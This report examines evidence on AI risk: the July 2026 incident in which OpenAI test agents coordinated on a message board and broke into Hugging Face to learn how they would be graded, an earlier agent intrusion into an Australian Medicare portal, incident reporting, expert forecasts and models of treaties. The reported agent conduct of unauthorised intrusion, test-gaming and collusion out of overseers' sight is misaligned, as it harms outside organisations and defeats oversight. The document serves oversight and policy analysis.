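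METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack, running programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtaining a limited amount of private data. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test would score them. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that a grader would check whether they had used the intended method.

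OpenAI could have discovered the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity caused an outage, the company opened a security investigation, but the people leading it did not realise that agents were communicating. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

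Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and a day later they connected them to the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

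Early accounts of an incident are often incomplete. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been trying to find the test's solutions, whereas METR concluded that most were looking for clues about the scoring. A week later, OpenAI added that agents had also got into accounts at four other services.

In August, OpenAI's staff documented an earlier break-in that they had found by reviewing past runs. On 19 June, an agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files from the portal. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

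Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed the break-in. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, but did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the email nine days after OpenAI sent it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay, but also said that an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the break-in.

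Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, but Services Australia did not notice its own in almost 12 weeks. The Medicare case might never have been recorded without OpenAI's review. Whether an incident is recorded depends partly on how closely the victim watches its systems and how thoroughly the developer searches its logs. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. That may be true, but it means the company was monitoring some of its most capable agents less closely than the ones it sells.

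### What a single incident can prove

One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm is possible. The July 2026 case showed that AI agents can break into a real company without a person telling them to. That may be all the evidence a regulator needs to decide whether developers should guard against such behaviour at all.

The record of this incident is far from enough to estimate a rate. The 700 agents that joined the attack were a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI started on the exercises, but the agents influenced one another, so their choices were not separate trials. If the message board had never appeared, perhaps none of them would have attacked Hugging Face. The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, some exercises had no solution, and the model mainly responsible was an exceptionally persistent one that OpenAI never intended to release.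 Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

One case is not enough to estimate a frequency precisely, even when the trials are independent and their total is known. If a company observes exactly one break-in in a billion runs, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of break-ins is about 0.025 to 5.6, a roughly 220-fold range.

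To estimate the danger, OpenAI would also need to count the runs in which an agent could reach outside systems and met an obstacle there, and then find out how many of those ended in a break-in. Its review covered billions of runs, according to Information Age. Comparing the Medicare case with all of them could make the danger look smaller than it is, because an agent fixing a spreadsheet without internet access, for example, has no opportunity to break into a government portal.

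### Why incident counts are not rates

The best-known annual figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. RockCyber's *AI incident and benchmark trends* gives them as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of about 55%. The number of incidents per use fell if AI use grew by more than 55% over the same period, and the true number of incidents may not have risen at all if journalists merely became more interested in AI. Aviation regulators can report accidents per million flights because they count the flights, but nobody keeps a comparable count of AI uses by type and risk.

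The totals also depend on where the editors look. The AI Incident Database (2026) describes its list as covering only a fraction of incidents, which are under-reported, and one of its editors found missed cases by searching news from south-eastern Europe and the Balkans. A better search therefore makes AI look more dangerous even if the harm it causes has not changed. The records are at least as likely to make AI look safer than it is, because a chatbot's bad medical advice seldom makes the news, and the person who received it may never learn that it was bad.

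The number of incidents also depends on how an incident is defined. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, as five if the four other services are counted separately, or as 700 if each agent is. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that draft EU guidance assumed one system and one occurrence per incident, which fits neither a group of cooperating agents nor many small harms that add up. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death, serious damage to property or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy* explains that the cause may be indirect, for example when a person acts on a faulty recommendation. By this definition, the Medicare break-in might not have counted even if it had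 happened in Europe, although regulators would want that kind of warning.

METR collects incidents involving AI agents from developers' public reports, companies' private disclosures, and cheating in its own tests, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). This is a good way to learn how agents misbehave. But a developer that tests and shares more will have more entries, so ranking companies by number of incidents could easily put the most careful one last.

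A legal duty to report would make the records less dependent on goodwill. By late 2026, such duties were patchy:

- In October, US agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI, all voluntary, as Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports. The White House separately called on companies to disclose incidents immediately. A bill described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days.
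- Once the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, the companies that provide them will have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and sooner in the gravest cases. That duty covers systems on the EU market, so it would not reach an unreleased model under test.
- Australia had agreed only to consider mandatory reporting, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

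Cyber-security law is stricter. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products in the EU have had to give warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in one of their products, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia, but the EU deadline probably would not have applied to it, because the duty falls on the maker of the flawed product, not the company whose agent exploited it.

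Reporting deadlines do not help with incidents that nobody has noticed. Analysts can sometimes estimate how many are missing by comparing two independently compiled lists. Suppose a news database holds 30 incidents of some type, company logs hold 20, and ten appear in both. The logs contain a third of the database's incidents, so they probably contain about a third of all incidents, which means the total is about 60. The two lists together hold 40 different incidents, so about 20 are missing from both. With real AI incidents, this estimate would probably be too low, because dramatic cases tend to appear on both lists and quiet ones on neither.

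### Who keeps the records, and why

Most records of benefit are by-products of ordinary business. GitHub, for example, logs every commit whether or not anyone plans to study it. But a record of harm usually requires someone to notice the harm, trace it to an AI system and decide to report it, and whoever makes that decision may have a strong reason to keep quiet.

| Record | Who holds it | What the holder can gain |
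|---|---|---|
| Code changes and staff use of AI | Employers | Proof that spending on AI pays off |
| Use of AI coding tools | Companies that sell them | Better tools and evidence for customers |
| Surveys of managers | Consultancies | Publicity and clients for advice on AI |
| Intrusions | The victim | Help from others and a warning to them, at some cost to its reputation |
| Misbehaviour during tests | AI developers | A chance to fix it and credit for openness, at the risk of stricter rules |
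| Public lists of incidents | Non-profits and researchers | Influence, which may grow with the number of incidents |

These interests do not make the records false. The company in He and colleagues' study supplied data but took no part in the analysis, and the results included an unflattering decline in human review. Demirer and colleagues used internal data from Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and still found that most of the extra activity never reached users. Findings that embarrass whoever supplied the data deserve more trust than flattering ones. OpenAI's admission that a team had seen warning signs in May is credible for the same reason.

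Selection bias is harder to correct. A company whose AI programme has failed is less likely to invite researchers to study it, and a developer can decide which incidents outsiders may examine. OpenAI chose the period and the questions for METR and Redwood's investigation. The scope excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. The investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

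As with METR's evaluation of Sol, OpenAI could keep non-public information out of the report. METR took no payment for the investigation, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. This admission is unusually frank, but honesty alone can't solve the problem, because investigators who depend on an invitation have a reason to be tactful.

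The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent researchers. A legal duty to do this would reduce the need for tact, but it could create a different problem. If a government punishes companies for the incidents they report but not for failing to look for them, the safest course for a developer is to leave its old logs unread, even though OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reading its old logs.

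## Forecasts and surveys of experts and the public

Logs and incident lists cover only past events that somebody noticed. For AI's later effects, governments rely mostly on people's judgement, which researchers collect from AI experts, practised forecasters and the public. These judgements can be described by their favourability, confidence and accuracy. Favourability is whether someone expects AI to do more good than harm. Confidence is how firmly they hold that view, or how narrow a range they give for a numerical forecast. Accuracy is how well a forecast matches events, which nobody knows until the date it was made for. Someone can be confident that AI will be bad for the country, or hopeful but unsure, and be wrong in either case. The claim that people judge AI's benefits more confidently than its risks is about confidence, but most opinion surveys measure favourability.

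### What experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

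The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to quote without its condition, which is that such a system will be built at some point. If the chance of that is 80%, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% and would pass 50% only in the late 2050s. This is a rough estimate, because the two medians may come from different people. The definition is also demanding, since a system that did all office work at six times the cost of human workers would not count. AI could therefore change a great deal long before 2050. In the same survey, experts on average gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much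 as electricity.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed a wider set of AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business article, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 people after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

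Respondents to an AI Impacts survey gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the survey asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. The 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and that the wording of the question affected their answers.

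AI Impacts also asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very large numbers. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The series also covers very good outcomes. Respondents divide a 100% probability among five possible outcomes of machines overtaking people, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as extinction. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, the median respondent in 2022 gave the worst outcome a 5% chance. In the 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance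 to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Many researchers evidently take both extremes seriously, so they seem unsure of the benefits as well as the risks.

Surveys like this have well-known defects. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, object that the questions are often ambiguous, that respondents have no training in forecasting, and that the results cannot show which of the disagreeing experts are more accurate. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many of its questions took the viewpoint of people who expect doom. If others declined for the same reason, the remaining answers are more pessimistic than the field as a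 whole. People who find the subject silly may also be less likely to respond than people who worry about it.

A median also leaves out people who think no number is possible. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about an AI catastrophe before 2050, three mathematics professors put the chance at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group said too little is known to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The third group describes uncertainty in Knight's sense. Some people share that view but still give a number. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to today's AI, said 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence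 Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts become more useful once somebody has checked them against what happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants estimated, among other things, the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and experts in the field put it at 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard.

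The usual measure of such a miss is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters' 2.3% scores (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% scores about 0.84, both much worse than 0.25. An event with an 8.6% chance happens about one time in twelve, so a single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting. The evidence is stronger here because both groups also underestimated progress on the tournament's other AI benchmarks.

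The 2026 panel may be repeating the error. In April, when the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours, the institute asked how long it would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, and the institute gives its 80% horizon as three hours and six minutes. The public's forecast for December had already failed, and the other two had almost no room left with more than seven months to go. (If Naam's figure of about four hours is right, all three had failed.)

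Longer forecasts have moved in the same direction. In AI Impacts' first survey, respondents expected machines to do every task by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. The direction of a good forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable, so repeated revisions towards earlier dates suggest that the old dates were too late, although there have been only three revisions and different people answered each time. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert and finds that every group has shortened its estimates and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

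A government mostly can't use these records to decide whose views on catastrophe deserve the most weight. A benchmark forecast concerns capability, the first step in the chain that leads to harm, while a forecast of catastrophe also depends on motives, access, safeguards and how a society responds. Someone who predicted every mathematics score correctly may know nothing about vaccines or power grids. In its tournament, the institute found little relation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how much long-term danger they saw.

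Forecasts of rare events are also very hard to score. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 0.3% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1%, according to Insider.gr's Greek reprint of a Bloomberg article. If no such catastrophe happens by then, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.002 (99.9% divided by 99.7%), which is too little to show which group forecast better. A catastrophe would favour the experts by a factor of three.

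The benchmark record matters indirectly, because experts' risk estimates depend on the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. If experts habitually underestimate progress, these answers imply that their overall figure of 5% should be higher. Raising it would correct for one known bias but wouldn't show that the 2% and 10% estimates were sensible.

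### Gains and harms on the same scale

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives the best recent comparison of expectations about AI's benefits. It covers academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters usually predict 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run, so all five groups expect moderately faster growth, whether from AI or something else.

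The groups are further apart on severe harm. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, about twice the superforecasters' 2.4%. Individuals differ far more than group medians do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed 1,321 researchers' answers to AI Impacts' 2023 question about extinction. The middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%.

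That comparison is weaker support than it appears for the claim that people judge benefits more confidently, because it compares group medians for ordinary growth with individual answers about extinction. The two effects differ in size as well as direction. A fairer test compares how much each forecast depends on assumptions about AI progress, and includes a harm with a long history. The institute asked about slow and rapid progress in both surveys, and Morningstar reports the growth figures for each case.

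| Median forecast by economists (growth) or AI experts (harms) | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly US economic growth by 2050 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If the two growth rates lasted from 2026 to 2050, the economy would be about 1.4 times as large under rapid progress as under slow progress. Cybercrime losses would be about 1.5 times as large, and the chance of catastrophe would be five times as high. Although cybercrime is a harm, its forecast varies about as little between the two scenarios as the growth forecast does, probably because the FBI has published losses for years and forecasters can extend that trend, which they can't do for catastrophe.

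The agreement about growth also weakens once AI becomes powerful. If AI progresses rapidly, economists predict growth of 3.5% by 2050 and AI experts predict 5.3%. Over 24 years, that difference would make the economy about 50% larger under the AI experts' forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* traces most of the disagreement among experts to what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less to how capable AI will become. The economists gave rapid progress only a 14% chance on average, so the overall median of 2.5% may be steady mainly because most people think it most likely that little unusual will happen. Forecasts of moderate harm are fairly steady too. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

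In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) split the variation in the panel's forecasts into differences between experts and the range each expert thought possible. Each accounted for roughly half, so about half of the variation would remain even if all the experts had the same best guess. The five identical medians for growth also don't show how wide a range each person had in mind.

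Forecasts can agree closely because they draw on the same sources. Kauk asked 241 AI models the extinction question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of the researchers' answers. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks they were probably repeating an average of what people had written. A minister who asks several chatbots will get similar figures and may mistake them for a consensus.

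In an earlier survey, the panel's members predicted what share of the panel would later say that each scenario for AI in 2030 matched reality best. The institute at first reported these answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the mistake, and the institute changed its wording. A predicted share can be very different from a probability. For example, an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario sees no chance that a majority will choose it.

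### How feelings join risk and benefit

Experts and the public assess risk differently, and psychologists have studied the difference since the 1970s. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) summarises studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities. Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the variation in the ratings. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly shared. Unfamiliarity is high for those that are new, invisible, delayed or unknown to science. Nuclear power scored high on both, and separate groups of students and women voters ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Risk experts ranked it twentieth because their rankings followed estimates of yearly deaths.

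AI falls at both ends of Slovic's scales. A chatbot that drafts an email is familiar and easy to stop using, while a system that escapes human control would be new, involuntary and possibly fatal to everyone. This may be why the same people can be frightened of AI and content with it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Among those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

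The most dreaded risks are not the main concern in every survey. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose their three main concerns for the next five years from a list of 24 risks. The most common choice, weapons and cyber-attacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Random choice would have put each risk on 12.5%, so the experts showed only limited agreement.

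People also tend to judge risk and benefit together. Dangerous technologies are often very useful, since nobody would tolerate them otherwise, but people usually rate technologies they see as highly beneficial as low in risk. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit*, had people rate a range of technologies and activities and found that this inverse relation depended on how good or bad each person felt about the item overall. Someone who liked pesticides saw large benefits and small risks, while someone who disliked them saw the reverse.

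In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane and colleagues (2000) used two experiments to test whether feeling comes before judgments of risk and benefit, which a correlation cannot show. In the first, people rated the risks and benefits of various activities, and some had to answer under time pressure. Those in a hurry showed a stronger inverse relation between the two ratings, as one would expect if they had less time to reason and relied more on feeling. In the second, students read a short text about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives that presented either the benefits or the risks as high or low. The text gave no information about the other quality, but many students changed their view of it too. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, and those who read that the risk was high tended to lower their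 estimate of the benefits.

This use of an overall feeling as a short cut is called the affect heuristic. Someone who reads that an AI system finds tumours earlier may then think it less likely to leak patients' records, though she has learned nothing about its security. Two survey answers, "large benefits" and "small risks", may therefore reflect the same feeling, and an analyst should not count them as separate evidence. But it isn't always a mistake to think that a system with larger benefits has smaller risks. A medical chatbot that often gets things wrong is both less useful and more dangerous than a reliable one.

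Brauner and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, applied this kind of research to AI. They asked about 1,100 people in Germany to rate 71 things AI might do or bring about, in areas from medicine to warfare, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Ratings of risk and benefit together accounted for almost all the differences in value between the items, and benefit counted for more. On the whole, people thought the developments likely but risky and of limited use. Brauner and colleagues gave the same items to 119 academic experts on AI, who expected more of them to happen, saw less risk and more benefit, and gave risk less weight in their overall judgement. These results fit the affect heuristic but don't demonstrate it, because people may have good reasons to rate an item about autonomous weapons badly on every scale. Separating feeling from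 reasoning would take an experiment like Finucane's second one.

### Experts, the public and different countries

AI experts in America are much more optimistic about AI than the public. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, which Portfolio also cites, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. When Pew asked about the effect on them personally, 76% of experts expected to benefit. Among the public, 24% expected to benefit, 43% expected harm and 33% were not sure. The experts were more favourable and more confident, but that does not make them right. They make their living from AI, and developers in METR's study misjudged their own speed.

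In another Pew survey, from June 2025, 57% of American adults rated AI's risks to society as high, and 25% rated its benefits as high. If benefits were simply easier to judge, one might expect people to rate them as high at least as often as risks. But these ratings don't measure how confident people are, since people can rate a risk as high because they are unsure about it.

The public is less favourable towards AI than experts and superforecasters are, even though it expects fewer disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. But the public gave only a 35% chance of a major AI harm event by 2050, while experts gave 62% and superforecasters 70%. The most likely explanation is that the public expects AI to have smaller effects,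 both good and bad. Its median forecast for when a system would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts. A less powerful technology would bring fewer cures and fewer catastrophes, but people would still face its everyday irritations.

In the same survey, 58.3% of experts thought AI would make people better at making difficult decisions. The public was divided, with 36.9% expecting people to get better and 39% expecting them to get worse. Most respondents in both groups, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public, expected AI to make people worse at forming personal relationships, a subject on which experts have no obvious advantage over anyone else.

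The public's 35% is hard to reconcile with YouGov's finding that 53% think AI is at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, which would be a much larger event. The samples and time frames differ, but the answer format probably matters more. "Somewhat likely" may mean 10% to one person and 60% to another, and some people choose it to express worry. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that no scientific method exists for calculating such odds. A government can reasonably use the 53% as evidence that many voters are uneasy, but not as an estimate of the danger.

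Opinion also varies greatly between countries. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 of them. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were mainly concerned, but only 16% in South Korea. People in all three countries can use much the same chatbots, so different evidence about the technology cannot explain the threefold difference. Trust in government, experience of earlier technologies and the tone of the news are more plausible causes, though a single survey can't separate their effects.

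To test the claim about confidence directly, researchers could ask the same people for a range on a benefit and a harm of similar size, probability and date, then score both when the date came. For instance, the institute could ask for an 80% range on the hours AI saves hospital staff by 2028 and on the hours those hospitals lose to cyber-attacks. It planned to follow its survey of major risks with one on benefits, so the same panel would at least answer both kinds of question.

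## Models and laboratory games of agreement between states

A government deciding whether to sign a treaty on AI has to forecast its own position as well as the technology. A limit on the most advanced systems hurts a country that would have built them far more than one that would not. A government that doesn't know whether it would have built them may find the limit easier to accept. But uncertainty about how close a disaster is, or what a rival is building in secret, tends to make agreement harder.

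### When nobody knows who will lead

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan set out the idea of a veil of uncertainty in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). People choosing a rule that will last for many years often can't tell whom it will favour, so even selfish people have a reason to choose a fair one. The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to treaties in *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989). He argued that negotiators find it easier to agree on fair terms when they can't foresee how those terms will affect their own countries.

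In an invented example, two states are racing to build a military AI system and could agree to ban it. Without a ban, the leader gains 6 and the laggard loses 10. With a ban, both get 0. If each has an even chance of leading, each expects 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10, or −2, from the race, so both accept the ban. A state that puts its chance of leading at p expects 16p − 10 from the race, so it refuses the ban if p is above 62.5%. A state that knows it will lead gains 6 by refusing, so it refuses the ban as it stands.

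Both governments can believe they have a better than 62.5% chance of leading, although at most one can be right. Uncertainty about who will lead then doesn't make them favor a ban, because neither government feels uncertain. Uncertainty also helps only when the loser of the race loses more than the leader gains. If the leader gained 12, a state with an even chance of leading would expect to gain 1 from the race, and both states would prefer racing to a ban.

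A known leader might still sign if the laggard paid it. Without the ban, the leader gains 6 and the laggard loses 10, a combined loss of 4, so there is room for a bargain. If the laggard paid 8 for the ban, for example, the leader would gain 8 and the laggard would lose 8, which is better for both. But it is hard to find something that a rich and powerful leader wants and a rival is willing to hand over.

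A long-lasting rule can also leave today's leader unsure whether the rule will help or hurt it. Suppose a state is certain to lead this year but has only an even chance of leading in each later year. Refusing a one-year ban gains it 6. Refusing a five-year ban gains it 6 in the first year but loses it an expected 2 in each of the next four, for a total of −2, so it does better to accept. A sunset clause makes a bad rule easier to end, but it could therefore make the leader less willing to sign. The leader also has to believe that whoever leads in later years won't withdraw.

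### When nobody knows what the technology will do

Rabitz expects uncertainty to prevent strong early rules on a new technology. He defines uncertainty as governments understanding a problem too poorly to estimate what they would gain or lose from each option. They may not know what harm the technology can cause, whether engineers can make it work, or whether it will be profitable. They also have different information, so they judge the advantages and disadvantages differently. Rabitz compares this with monetary policy, where governments have tried to coordinate while relying on different models of the world economy.

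Such a disagreement could easily block the ban in the example. Both states may accept that they have an even chance of leading, but one may think the laggard loses 10 while the other thinks it loses only 2. The second state then expects to gain 2 from the race, so it refuses the ban.

Most scholars who treat states as rational actors think that uncertainty hinders cooperation, according to Rabitz. He cites one of them, Carsten Helm, for the view that uncertainty gives states a pretext for not cooperating, although the title of Helm's article on acid rain includes the phrase "the veil of uncertainty". Forecasts about AI could easily provide such a pretext. Suppose the race might also cause a disaster in which each state loses 100. Even a state known to be leading would then accept the ban if it thought the chance of disaster was above 6%. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe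 fall on both sides of that figure, so a government could find expert support for either decision.

Brennan and Buchanan's argument is compatible with Rabitz's. Behind their veil, people do not know who will gain from a rule but otherwise understand its effects, whereas Rabitz is mainly concerned with governments that do not understand the effects. He also thinks uncertainty hinders agreement because governments cannot form precise preferences tied to their core interests. This part of his theory is less convincing, since a government without settled interests also has less to defend. His evidence cannot settle the point because it consists of two cases, synthetic biology and nuclear power, and in both he has to compare the rules states adopted with stronger ones they might have adopted.

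Rabitz's other obstacle is the unequal spread of technology. States that have a technology mostly see its benefits, while states that lack it mostly see the harm it may do them from abroad. Countries with strong cyber-warfare forces, for instance, are less inclined to accept controls on them. Rabitz's theory and the veil of uncertainty both predict this, because a state that already has the technology knows it is the leader. Rabitz points out that AI research is concentrated in a few places. Most governments therefore already know they won't build the most advanced systems, and the veil could apply only to the handful that might.

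The two theories differ on timing. If the veil makes agreement possible, states should negotiate early, before anyone knows who will lead. Rabitz expects agreement to become easier later, as evidence accumulates and the technology spreads to more countries. But by then lock-in has set in, so states turn their early, soft rules into law without changing much of the content. Under this theory, early rules on AI would be weak, and later ones would change little of importance.

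That may be too gloomy, and Rabitz does not think every attempt must fail. States can link issues, for example by accepting a limit on one technology in return for a concession on trade. But Rabitz may be too hopeful in assuming that uncertainty falls as a technology matures. AI changes so fast that governments could easily be as uncertain about the systems of 2030 as they are about today's.

### What states do without an agreement

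The value of an agreement depends on how dangerous the race would be without one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to be first with a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. Each state has a fixed level of capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

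Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a state, and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins and avoids a disaster, the loser gets 1 − η, where η stands for enmity, or how much a state minds its rival winning. At η = 1, a state thinks its rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The chance of winning is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

The lead is a state's performance minus its rival's, and Emery-Xu and colleagues call m decisiveness. Luck matters a great deal when m is low, but even a small lead makes victory almost certain when m is high.

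Suppose two equally capable states both choose full safety, and η is 0.9. Each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55, to each. One state considers cutting its safety to 0.8, which means a 20% chance of disaster if it wins.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning after the cut | Value of the race after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.61 |
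| 20 | 98% | 0.79 |

The cut makes the state worse off when m is 1 but better off when m is 5 or 20, in which case its rival is also tempted to cut.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then vary what the states know. If neither state knows even its own capability, both choose the same level of safety. If each knows only its own, strong states choose more safety because their strength allows it, and weak states choose less. When capabilities are public, the gap between them determines how much risk the states take.

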